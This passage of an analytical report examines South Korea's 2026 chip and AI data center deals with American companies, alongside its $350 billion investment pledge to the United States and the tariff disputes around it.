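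| SK Group | Over 50,000 | First phase due by late 2027 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Data center at Saemangeum still a plan in June 2026 |
| Naver | Over 60,000 | About 100,000 in its whole fleet by July 2026 |

The government planned to start with 13,000 GPUs at three Korean cloud companies. If the 9,704 for 2026 are in addition to those, the government will have about 45% of its share. Naver may also have received many of its GPUs, but its fleet of 100,000 includes machines it already owned. Nobody appears to have published a running count for all 260,000.

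Nvidia did not disclose the financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea's Biggest Companies* (2025). Naver's July project costs $100,000 per GPU, including the building. At that rate, the 2025 deals would total about $26 billion, which is probably too high because some of the chips are cheaper models for simulation and graphics.

SK may have announced part of its share more than once. In October 2025, SK Group announced plans for an "AI factory" with more than 50,000 GPUs, which would also rent computing power to outside customers. The first phase was due to be completed in late 2027 (NVIDIA, 2025). In June and July 2026, SK Telecom announced that its first AI factory with Nvidia would open in 2027 and sell computing power as a cloud service. Both plans could easily refer to the same machines, but the companies haven't explained how they are related.

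### Amazon's data center in Ulsan

SK's agreement with Amazon Web Services is older than either of these and has made more progress. In June 2025, the two companies agreed on a 15-year partnership in which SK would build a data center in Ulsan and Amazon would run its AI cloud there, according to SK Group (2025). Daum's *SK Group teams up with AWS* puts the cost at 7 trillion won, or $5.1 billion, for 103 megawatts and 60,000 GPUs. That is about $50 billion per gigawatt, the same as Naver's project a year later.

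Amazon was to provide $4 billion of the $5.1 billion. SK Telecom is still looking for a customer to make a similar commitment to its larger sites.

SK was still building the Ulsan data center in late 2026. SK Group announced that it would open in 2027, but the original schedule, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build 100 MW Data Center in Ulsan*, had only about 40 megawatts due by November 2027. The rest was due by February 2029, three and a half years after the planned groundbreaking.

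### Nvidia's June announcements in Seoul

Jensen Huang spent several days in Seoul in early June 2026, meeting Chey and the heads of most of the big Korean technology groups. On June 8, Nvidia announced agreements with SK hynix, SK Telecom, Naver and the industrial group Doosan. None of the companies disclosed a value, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants including SK Group*.

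SK hynix and Nvidia agreed to develop memory together for four Nvidia product lines, from Vera Rubin supercomputers to robot computers. NVIDIA (2026) also described plans to use Nvidia software to speed up SK hynix's chip simulations and to build virtual copies of its factories, where engineers can test changes before making them.

Huang told reporters that the memory deal would run for more than two years and that the companies could keep extending it. "We are securing a long-term agreement," he said, according to Nam (2026), in *SK, Nvidia form ‘long-term’ partnership for chip design, AI infrastructure*. He added that Nvidia already bought "billions and billions of dollars" of memory from SK hynix each year and that these purchases would grow substantially. Nothing in that remark suggested a $500 billion partnership, although Huang may have chosen not to disclose the figure yet.

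According to NVIDIA (2026), SK Telecom planned a "gigawatt-scale" AI cloud and would open the first data center in 2027. Naver planned to start with 55 megawatts in Sejong and also work toward a gigawatt. Huang announced further cooperation with LG on humanoid robots and data center cooling, and with Hyundai on cars and robots. Of these, only the work with Hyundai reappeared at the July summit.

### Why the megaprojects have so many price tags

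On June 29, Lee presented three megaprojects for chip plants, AI data centers and physical AI, mostly outside the Seoul area. Samsung and SK hynix would each build two memory plants in the southwest. Companies would also build robot factories, HBM facilities in the central Chungcheong region, and data centers around the country.

Published costs ranged from $518 billion to about $3 trillion. The table converts the won figures at the June rate of about 1,543 won to the dollar.

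| Published figure | In dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 800 trillion won | $518 billion | Four memory plants in the southwest |
| "More than $576 billion" | $576 billion | Those plants, HBM facilities in Chungcheong and probably some regional spending |
| $880 billion | $880 billion | Probably the southwestern plants and the first phase of data centers |
| 1,558 trillion won | $1.01 trillion | All three megaprojects |
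| 4,700 trillion won | $3.0 trillion | Long-term domestic plans, mainly Samsung's and SK's |

Kim Tong-hyung of the Associated Press used the smallest figure only for the new southwestern chip hub. *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub* (Yi, 2026) does the same, with a slightly different exchange rate.

Reuters' $576 billion figure almost certainly excludes the data centers, although it looks like the cost of the whole program in the version of the article that The Standard published. That version lists 800 trillion won for the southwestern plants, 81 trillion for Chungcheong, and 5–20 trillion from local governments in the southwest. Using the low end of that range, the total is 886 trillion won, or about $574 billion. PYMNTS, citing the same Reuters reporters, describes the $576 billion as semiconductor investment.

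The official total is 1,558 trillion won, according to Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, on the president's website. It includes 550 trillion won for data centers. Bae (2026), in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*, rounds the total down and puts the chip plants at 881 trillion. Chips and data centers together cost 1,431 trillion, leaving 127 trillion for robots, chip materials and everything else.

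The much larger totals include spending well beyond the three projects. Samsung planned to invest 2,450 trillion won in South Korea between 2026 and 2040, and SK had long-term plans worth about 2,100 trillion, according to a Reuters summary of the announcements. Together that is 4,550 trillion won, close to the 4,700 trillion that Kim Yong-beom discussed before the summit. Samsung's figure includes an expansion already under way at Pyeongtaek. SK's includes about 1,000 trillion won for data centers, so 헤럴드경제 미주판 is wrong to describe the 4,700 trillion as chip investment.

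SK's total of 2,100 trillion won is also very long-term. Chey expected the group to invest more than 100 trillion won a year in South Korea over the next ten years. At exactly 100 trillion a year, reaching the total would take until 2047. SK hynix said it would build its southwestern plants in stages, subject to demand and board approval.

Those plants will contribute little to the July deals. If SK hynix broke ground at the end of 2027 and took a little over three years to reach full output, as it did in Cheongju, the plant would be ready in early 2031, a few months before the five years end. Lee's opponents questioned whether he chose the southwest for political reasons, since 85% of voters there had backed him. Industry experts worried that the region might not be able to provide enough power, water and skilled workers in time.

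### SK's 5 gigawatts by 2029

SK, the energy and retail group GS, and Naver would build the first phase of the data center program, which totals 8.4 gigawatts. SK would build 5 gigawatts of that by 2029, according to the science ministry's July summary. At the program's average cost per gigawatt, SK's part would cost about 327 trillion won, or $212 billion.

The government's target was only to begin construction by the first half of 2028, so the 2029 date probably refers to money committed rather than finished data centers. Bae writes that the companies would *invest* the 550 trillion won through 2029, which could include orders for equipment that arrives later.

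SK's projects with Nvidia, Anthropic and Amazon, which make up about 4 of the 5 gigawatts announced in July, fit within this June plan. So the summit probably added no capacity beyond what SK had already promised. SK had named no partners or customers for the data centers when it planned them, and the summit gave it possible ones.

Kim Yong-beom described the July deals in much the same way before the summit. He said the government had announced in June that companies would build data centers by 2035, and now there would be firm agreements with the companies that wanted to use them. He said the only remaining task was to find land. This was too optimistic, as SK Telecom was still negotiating with customers in November.

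He also said the numbers from San Francisco would help people understand the 4,700 trillion won. 헤럴드경제 took this to mean that the summit total might be larger, but it came to 1,375 trillion. The 4,700 trillion is what Korean companies plan to spend, while most of the 1,375 trillion is what American companies plan to pay them. Large orders make new factories easier to justify. But if the 4,700 trillion is spread evenly through 2040, it averages about 313 trillion won a year, more than the 275 trillion a year in the July deals, so Samsung and SK would need a lot of other income to pay for it all.

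### June and July side by side

Nvidia's three largest Korean agreements from June all returned in July. The table compares their main elements.

| Deal | Element | June 2026 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix–Nvidia | Developing memory together | Included | Included | Repeated |
| | Length of supply | More than two years, extendable | Five years, according to Kim Yong-beom | Apparently longer |
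| | AI for chip design and factories | Included | Not mentioned | Not repeated |
| | Value | None | Most of $500 billion | New |
| SK Telecom–Nvidia | Size | "Gigawatt-scale" | Up to 2 GW | Grew |
| | First opening | 2027 | 2027 | Repeated |
| | Customers | South Korea, later the rest of Asia | South Korea and the Asia-Pacific | Slightly wider |
| | Value | None | Part of the same $500 billion | New |
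| Naver–Nvidia | First stage | 55 MW | 200 MW by 2028 | Grew |
| | Long-term goal | Gigawatt scale | 1 GW | Repeated |
| | AI models based on Nvidia's | Included | Included | Repeated |
| | Funding | None announced | $1 billion from Nvidia, up to $9 billion from Brookfield | New |

In their July release, Nvidia and SK call the memory agreement a "follow-up measure" to their earlier partnership. The companies published no volumes either time, so it is unclear what Nvidia gained between June and July. It seems more likely that they had already discussed most of the volume in June and waited for the president's summit to announce a figure than that they negotiated a much larger deal in those seven weeks. Kim's remark that long-discussed contracts would come out all at once supports the first explanation.

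SK Telecom's plans had probably grown before the summit as well. The July release mentions "recently announced plans" for a 2-gigawatt cloud, while the June release described it only as "gigawatt-scale". The July wording may refer to the plans for more than 2 gigawatts in the southeast that SK Telecom's chief executive presented early that month.

Naver's project changed the most. In June, NVIDIA (2026) described a 55-megawatt data center and a distant goal, with no outside investor. By the summit, the first stage was more than three times as large, and NVIDIA (2026) named two investors and the amounts they planned to provide. The sections on AI models are nearly the same in both releases.

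### What first appeared in July

The next table divides the $950 billion by what the companies had made public before the summit.

| Part of the total | Value | Share | Before July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK–Nvidia | $500 billion | 53% | Announced in June without a value |
| SK's other customers | $250 billion | 26% | A Microsoft contract reportedly under negotiation; otherwise unknown |
| Samsung–Broadcom | $200 billion | 21% | No known announcement |

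The Samsung–Broadcom deal is therefore the only large part of the total that was clearly new. It is also one of the least certain parts, because it is a memorandum with no firm order behind it.

The main new data center project was Anthropic's, at one gigawatt. Nvidia's and Naver's plans dated from June, and Amazon's would extend the partnership in Ulsan. Brookfield was a new investor, and Samsung SDS's agreement with Anthropic was their first formal partnership.

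OpenAI signed none of the July agreements, despite the headline of the Indian news agency IANS's report, *S. Korea, Nvidia, OpenAI in $950B AI Deal* (2026). Some of its demand may still be included in the total under Broadcom's name. In June, OpenAI unveiled its first AI chip, Jalapeno, which it designed with Broadcom and which TSMC was to manufacture, according to *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*, a Reuters story published by KSL. If Broadcom buys Samsung memory for OpenAI's chips, part of the $200 billion will be demand that Samsung had already announced in October 2025, measured in wafers.

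## Korea's investment pledges to the United States

South Korea has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The pledge funds power plants and shipyards in the United States. It is separate from the July deals, which mainly bring American payments to chip factories in South Korea. By December 8, 2026, Seoul had sent $2.4 billion, less than 1% of the pledge, and was deciding whether to send another $7.6 billion.

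### The 2025 bargain

The two governments announced the outline of the deal on July 30, 2025, and signed a memorandum of understanding that November. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) divides the total into $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other strategic investments, in fields such as energy, chips and AI. In return, the United States set a general tariff of 15% on Korean goods. Carmakers had the most to gain because they would otherwise have paid 25%, as Ramage explains in *U.S., South Korea Move to Lock In Lower Tariff Rate*.

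The Korean government has to provide the $200 billion in cash. The $150 billion for shipbuilding can also take the form of loans, guarantees and direct investment by Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025). A guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails to pay, so South Korea could meet much of the shipbuilding pledge without spending the money. Korean companies also keep the profits from shipbuilding.

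The terms for the $200 billion are less favorable to South Korea. A committee under the US commerce secretary recommends projects to the US president, who chooses among them. The committee must first consult a Korean committee and may recommend only "commercially reasonable" investments. According to the memorandum's Korean text, South Korea has to commit the money by January 19, 2029, the day before Donald Trump's term ends.

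The two countries split each project's returns equally until South Korea has recovered its money with interest. After that, the United States takes 90%. If South Korea pays the full cost of a power plant that earns $1 billion a year after costs, it gets $500 million a year at first and $100 million a year later.

South Korea has some protection. It can't be required to pay more than $20 billion a year, so the $200 billion would take at least ten years, and payments could continue into the mid-2030s even if Trump chooses every project by 2029. The news agency Newsis reports that Korean law also defines a commercially reasonable investment as one expected to produce enough cash to repay principal and interest.

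The memorandum is not a treaty, and KEI's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) says it is enforced by the threat of tariffs. (KEI, the Korea Economic Institute of America, is a Washington think tank that distributes work on behalf of a Korean state institute.) If South Korea stops paying, Washington can tax almost everything it exports to the United States. Under the July memorandum between Samsung and Broadcom, by contrast, Samsung loses a sale if Broadcom orders less than expected.

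### The companies' separate $150 billion

A second $150 billion figure dates from August 2025, when President Lee visited the White House. South Korea's business lobby said Korean companies would invest that much in the United States, in industries from chips to nuclear power. It gave no breakdown or timetable, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korean firms pledge US$150 billion in US investments at summit*. The total was about six times what Korean companies invested in the United States in 2024, which implies about $25 billion for that year. They could therefore meet the pledge in about six years without increasing their annual investment.

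Kim Yong-beom said the total would include projects already announced, among them Samsung's chip factory in Texas and Hyundai's car factory in Georgia. Hyundai added $5 billion to its US plan for 2025 to 2028, raising it from $21 billion to $26 billion.

The company plans are formally separate from the $350 billion pledge, but the two may overlap. Kim also mentioned an expansion by the shipbuilder Hanwha at its US shipyard, which could count toward both figures if the American committee approves it as a shipbuilding investment. Adding the two figures to get $500 billion could therefore count some investment twice.

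Free Malaysia Today's list of investment plans from the August summit also includes Korean Air's $36.2 billion order for 103 Boeing aircraft. The order is a purchase, and it resembles the July chip deals more closely than anything in the pledge does. Korean Air is buying American planes for its own business, much as Nvidia buys Korean memory.

### A law and a new state investor

On March 12, 2026, the Korean parliament passed a special law to carry out the pledge, and it took effect on June 18, according to *3,500억 달러 대미투자의 본질* (2026), a report from PwC's Korean research institute, 삼일PwC경영연구원. The law provides for a state company, the Korea-US Strategic Investment Corporation (KUIC), to manage the money. Osterberg writes in *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU* that both main political camps supported the law after Trump threatened higher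 tariffs if Korea did not act.

It also gives Seoul a way to approve projects that aren't commercially reasonable. This weakens the main safeguard, since a government under enough pressure could approve an unprofitable project this way.

The POSCO Research Institute, which belongs to the Korean steel group, warned in April that the law still needed detailed rules on how officials judge a project's viability, ask to renegotiate and get information about the investment. Getting that information became a problem within months.

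By August, South Korea had still not announced a project, while Japan, which had a similar agreement, had announced several. Osterberg attributes part of the delay to the time Seoul spent on the law and KUIC. The governments also disagreed about the terms. The memorandum calls for "U.S. ownership" of the projects but does not specify whether the owner should be the American government or a private company.

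### The disputes of September 2026

The first candidate was a gas-fired power plant in Encinal, Texas. In late July, Money Today put its cost at $19.8 billion and expected an announcement in August. By September the cost had risen 13% to $22.3 billion, and the two sides were arguing over who would bear further increases and who would own the plant (Nam (2026), in *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms*).

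Later that month, the United States made further demands, asking South Korea to invest in a gas project in Alaska, accept a different division of profits and pay money in advance, according to *리스크 떠넘긴 美에 李 “수용 불가”…2000억불 대미 투자 합의 '급제동'* (안, 2026). President Lee said publicly that some of these demands were hard to accept. The United States was also pressing South Korea on other matters, including chips and sending forces to the Strait of Hormuz.

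Each side got part of what it wanted. South Korea kept the equal split and improved its terms. *트럼프 "한국, 알래스카 LNG 개발" 확정?* (이, 2026) reports that one umbrella company will own all the projects and pool their returns. The American share will not rise to 90% on any project until South Korea has recovered its money on all of them. For example, if the Texas plant pays back its cost by 2045 but a reactor does not, the United States will have to wait for the reactor to do so before taking 90% of the plant's returns. Without pooling, it would start taking that share in 2045.

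The governments also agreed to write the limits on South Korea's payments, $20 billion a year and $200 billion in total, into the umbrella company's legally binding operating agreement. This will give the limits more legal force than South Korea's promise to pay.

The United States received the first payment within a day of announcing the project and asked for three times as much two weeks later.

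### One approved project and two plans

On September 30, the two governments published a joint fact sheet on three energy projects. The table compares its terms with what Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the White House that day.

| Project | Cost | Terms in the fact sheet | White House description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: gas power plant in Texas | $22.3 billion | Judged commercially reasonable; going ahead | Part of the $200 billion South Korea "will invest" |
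| Power: eight nuclear reactors | Up to $120 billion | A framework for cooperation | Part of the same $200 billion |
| North: gas pipeline and export terminal in Alaska | No agreed amount | Work begins if the project is commercially reasonable and meets legal requirements | "Just over $50 billion invested in Alaska" |

Only the Texas plant, which accounts for 11% of the $200 billion, is an approved investment. According to *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* (Lee, 2026), South Korea will pay for the whole plant. The American companies Related and NextEra Energy lead the project. The first 1,952 megawatts should start operating in 2029, and the rest by 2032. Data center operators will pay a fixed charge for the capacity they reserve, plus the cost of fuel. They had not signed a contract when the governments announced the plant, and the Korean ministry expected to finalize one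 in 2027.

South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, defended the investment by saying that 6.5 gigawatts multiplied by "$70 or $80" gives a stable cash flow. He presumably meant dollars per megawatt-hour. At that price, the plant would earn $4.0–4.5 billion a year if it always ran at full power. South Korea's half would repay $22.3 billion in 10 or 11 years without interest, or in roughly 14 to 17 years with interest at 5%. No plant runs at full power all year, and these figures leave out operating costs, so repayment would take longer. The investment could still work, but only if customers keep paying for decades.

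The nuclear plan is much larger and less certain. It consists of two Korean-designed reactors and six from the American company Westinghouse. South Korea would provide up to $30 billion for each pair, including $5 billion for unexpected costs. These reserves count toward the $200 billion even if they aren't spent, and the Korean fund doesn't have to cover costs above $30 billion per pair. If all eight reactors cost what the governments expect, South Korea would get credit for $120 billion after spending $100 billion.

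Each reactor project still needs a site, a review of its commercial prospects and a report to parliament. The industry ministry said no specific nuclear project had been decided.

### Alaska

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes only "a plan to work together" on the Alaska gas project. Trump, however, spoke as if South Korea had already agreed to pay for it, listing "at long last, the Alaska liquefied natural gas pipeline" among the things that Korean money would build.

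Kim Jung-kwan protested to Lutnick the next morning that the announcement "went far beyond what was agreed" (Lee, 2026, *Korea protests US' unilateral announcement on Alaska LNG project*). Kim's ministry said it had not decided whether to invest or how much. President Lee repeated on X that the project would first have to prove commercially viable and comply with Korean law.

The fact sheet supports the Korean account on every point in dispute. It gives no amount for Alaska and makes even the start of work conditional. But Trump's version would bring the total close to $200 billion. The Texas plant and the reactors add up to $142.3 billion, and Alaska, at its usually reported cost of $54 billion, would raise that to $196.3 billion. Without Alaska, Washington has to find nearly $58 billion of other projects before January 2029 to reach $200 billion.

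Kim Jung-kwan has said that the project's commercial prospects are poor and that Seoul would not invest for strategic reasons alone. The pipeline would run 1,300 kilometers through a cold region where workers are scarce. Washington has offered to provide tariff relief on steel and arrange long-term buyers for the gas, and it may take over the project's license from private companies. These measures could shift some of the investment's risk from South Korea to American taxpayers or gas buyers.

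Trump can also press Seoul with tariffs. Ko (2026) reports in *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* that he threatened to double them if South Korea stayed out of the project. The Korean government might accept a project that loses several billion dollars to avoid a 30% tariff on its exports, despite the law's provisions on commercial viability.

### The first $2.4 billion

South Korea sent its first payment, $2.4 billion for the Texas plant, on October 1 (손, 2026, *대미투자 첫 24억弗 송금…韓은 일정대로, 美 발표가 늦었다*). The money came from foreign currency that the Bank of Korea and a government exchange fund already held, according to *첫 대미투자 24억달러, 외화자산 활용…원전 100억달러는 사업성 검토 후 집행* (임, 2026). The government therefore didn't have to sell won to buy dollars, which could have weakened the won.

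Critics objected that Seoul paid almost immediately, although the memorandum appeared to call for payment *after* 45 days. The finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, told parliament on October 6 that negotiators had worked on the basis of payment *within* 45 days, and that the two countries could agree to an earlier date (김 (2026), in *대미투자 MOU '45일 이후' 송금 공방…이형일 "합의 시 당길 수 있어*). His second point is stronger, since both governments did agree to the date. But if the memorandum sets a minimum waiting period, its purpose is to give South Korea time to check a project and raise the money, and Seoul gave up that time on the first payment.

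On October 15, the United States asked for another $7.6 billion, according to *정부, 대미투자 1호 사업에 76억달러 추가 송금 검토…확정시 누적 송금 규모 100억달러* (권, 2026). In early December, the newspaper Chosun Ilbo reported that the Korean government didn't know how the first $2.4 billion had been spent (*정부, 미국에 3조2000억원 보내고 어디에 썼는지조차 파악 못 해*, 채, 2026). Four days later, the finance ministry said it had obtained documents from the American side and was checking whether the project's progress justified the new request. KUIC has until December 22 to decide, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea reviews US request for 2nd payment for Texas energy project* (2026).

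If KUIC approves the request, South Korea will have paid $10 billion, or 45% of the plant's cost, before construction starts in 2027. Some of the money could be for turbines, which buyers often have to order years ahead. Even so, that is a lot to pay before the plant has a finalized power contract.

Washington wants up to $10 billion by the end of December for reactor parts that take a long time to make. Together with the $2.4 billion and the $7.6 billion, the full $10 billion would bring the total to exactly $20 billion, the most South Korea can be asked to pay in a year. The American side may therefore be trying to use the whole allowance for 2026. Kwon put the total after a second payment at $10 billion, which implies that none of the nuclear money had been sent by December 8.

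### The pledges and the July deals compared

| | Who pays | Who receives the money | Where the assets are | What the parties promised | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion of strategic investment | The Korean government | US project companies and their suppliers, some of them Korean | United States | Cash for projects the US president chooses, up to $20 billion a year | Washington, by raising tariffs |
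| $150 billion for shipbuilding | Korean shipbuilders and lenders | Shipyards and ship buyers | Mainly the United States | Investment, loans and guarantees | Washington, by raising tariffs |
| Companies' $150 billion of plans | Korean companies | Mostly their own US businesses | United States | Plans with no timetable | Nobody |
| July chip deals | US technology companies | Samsung and SK hynix | Mainly South Korea | Intended purchases, some now under contract | Nobody, except where the companies have signed supply contracts |
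| July data center deals | SK Telecom, Naver and foreign investors | Nvidia, other equipment makers and Korean builders | South Korea | Plans, except for Naver's first 200 megawatts | The parties to Naver's contracts |

Neither government appears to count the July deals toward the pledges. Kim Yong-beom said the chip agreements were not investment, and the US fact sheet from September lists only the energy projects as results of the $350 billion bargain. Kim Jung-kwan was in Washington negotiating the Texas plant from July 22 to 25, while President Lee was presenting the chip deals in San Francisco, so the Korean government was handling the two separately. In August, a month after the summit, Osterberg wrote that Seoul had yet to announce an investment under the memorandum.

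The July deals wouldn't count toward the pledge, which requires Korean money to go into American projects that the US president has selected. When Microsoft buys server memory from SK hynix, American money goes to a Korean company, and the president doesn't select the purchase.

Adding the $950 billion to the $350 billion pledge makes no sense either. The $950 billion is mostly expected revenue, out of which Samsung and SK hynix have to pay for factories, materials and staff, while the pledge is capital that South Korea hopes to get back with interest. Subtracting one from the other to see which country gains more is no better, because the sums cover different periods and are not equally certain.

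The July total averages $190 billion a year, while the cash part of the pledge can't exceed $20 billion a year, or about 11% of that. If the chip deals come close to their stated value, they would bring in far more dollars than the government has to send out. Those dollars would belong to Samsung and SK hynix, but the companies convert some of their dollars into won to pay wages and taxes, which would help support the currency while the government sends money abroad.

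The pledge could also increase demand for Korean memory. The Texas plant is meant to supply data centers with almost 6.5 gigawatts, more than the 5 gigawatts that SK Telecom and Naver plan in South Korea. At Naver's rate of 2 kilowatts per GPU, the plant could power about 3.2 million GPUs. South Korea would be paying for the electricity that American companies need to use Korean memory. This potential demand is probably a better reason for choosing the plant than any in the official fact sheet, although Samsung and SK hynix can already sell all the memory they make.

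### Tariffs on Korean chips

Chips are the strongest link between the pledge and the July deals because the 15% tariff ceiling does not clearly cover them. The United States taxes imported chips under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Lutnick said in October 2025 that chip tariffs were not part of the deal with South Korea, according to investingLive's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announces South Korea $200M investment* (2025).

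The final text from November promises South Korea terms on chips "no less favorable" than those in a possible later agreement. The Korean government takes this to mean an agreement with Taiwan, its main competitor in chips. An earlier version had made a broader promise, that South Korea would be treated no worse than "any other country", according to KEI's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*.

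The US promise protects Korean companies from losing business to Taiwanese ones over tariffs, but doesn't guarantee a low rate. The United States could charge both countries 25% and still keep it. If Taiwanese companies can avoid the tariff by building factories in the United States, Korean companies might have to build there too to get the same terms.

In October 2026, Ko reported that the United States had put a further 12.5% tariff on Korean goods over concerns about forced labor. Chips were exempt because Section 232 already covered them. A separate American investigation into industrial overcapacity in 16 economies could lead to new tariffs on chips. Memory is scarce in 2026, with SK hynix's customers asking for twice what it can supply, but the investigation covers many industries.

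The importer pays a tariff, so the American companies that signed the July deals would be the first to pay a tariff on memory. If Broadcom imported $40 billion of Samsung's products a year directly into the United States, a 15% tariff would cost it $6 billion a year. During a shortage, Broadcom would probably have to bear that cost, because it couldn't find enough memory elsewhere. If memory became plentiful, Broadcom could demand a lower price, and Samsung would bear much of the cost.

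Much of the HBM would avoid a tariff that applied only to loose chips. SK hynix can ship the memory to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to Nvidia's processors, and it then enters the United States inside a finished product. Whether anyone pays depends on how the tariff treats chips inside servers. The server memory that Microsoft wants is more exposed if it arrives as separate modules, though Microsoft can have its servers assembled abroad. HBM for data centers in South Korea would face an American tariff only if it passed through the United States on the way.

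### Pressure to build memory plants in America

The US government would like Korean companies to make more chips in the United States, but the pledge is a poor way to pay for it. Osterberg points out that under the memorandum, South Korea supplies the money while American owners hold the project. That can work for a power plant, which one company can own and another can run. A memory maker, however, would have to put its most valuable manufacturing secrets into a factory it didn't own. It also needs little of the government's money, because investors are eager to finance AI chips.

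Kim Jung-kwan suggested before the September announcement that chip projects were unlikely to be among the first investments, despite American enthusiasm for them. None of the three energy projects includes a chip plant. That leaves tariffs as the US government's main tool for bringing memory production to the United States. A high tariff on imported memory, with an exemption for companies that build in the country, would give Samsung and SK hynix a reason to move some production there at their own expense.

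A new memory plant in the United States would do little for supply under the July deals. If work started in early 2027 and went as quickly as at SK hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, the plant would reach full output in the spring or summer of 2030, about a year before the deals' five years end, and it could easily take longer. Samsung broke ground on its Texas chip factory in 2022 and was still moving in equipment in October 2026, although a lack of customers caused part of that delay. SK hynix announced a plant in Indiana in 2024, but it is for packaging HBM, so the DRAM inside would still have to come from South Korea.

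For most of the five years, a tariff would raise the price of Korean memory without giving American buyers another source for much of it. Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom therefore have good reason to lobby against one, so the July deals give Seoul allies in Washington on this issue.

The risk to South Korea is greater after 2030. SK hynix plans to build its southwestern memory plants, part of the three megaprojects, in stages. If American tariffs are high when it decides on a later stage, it could put that capacity in the United States instead. SK hynix might earn about the same revenue, but South Korea would lose the exports and many of the jobs.
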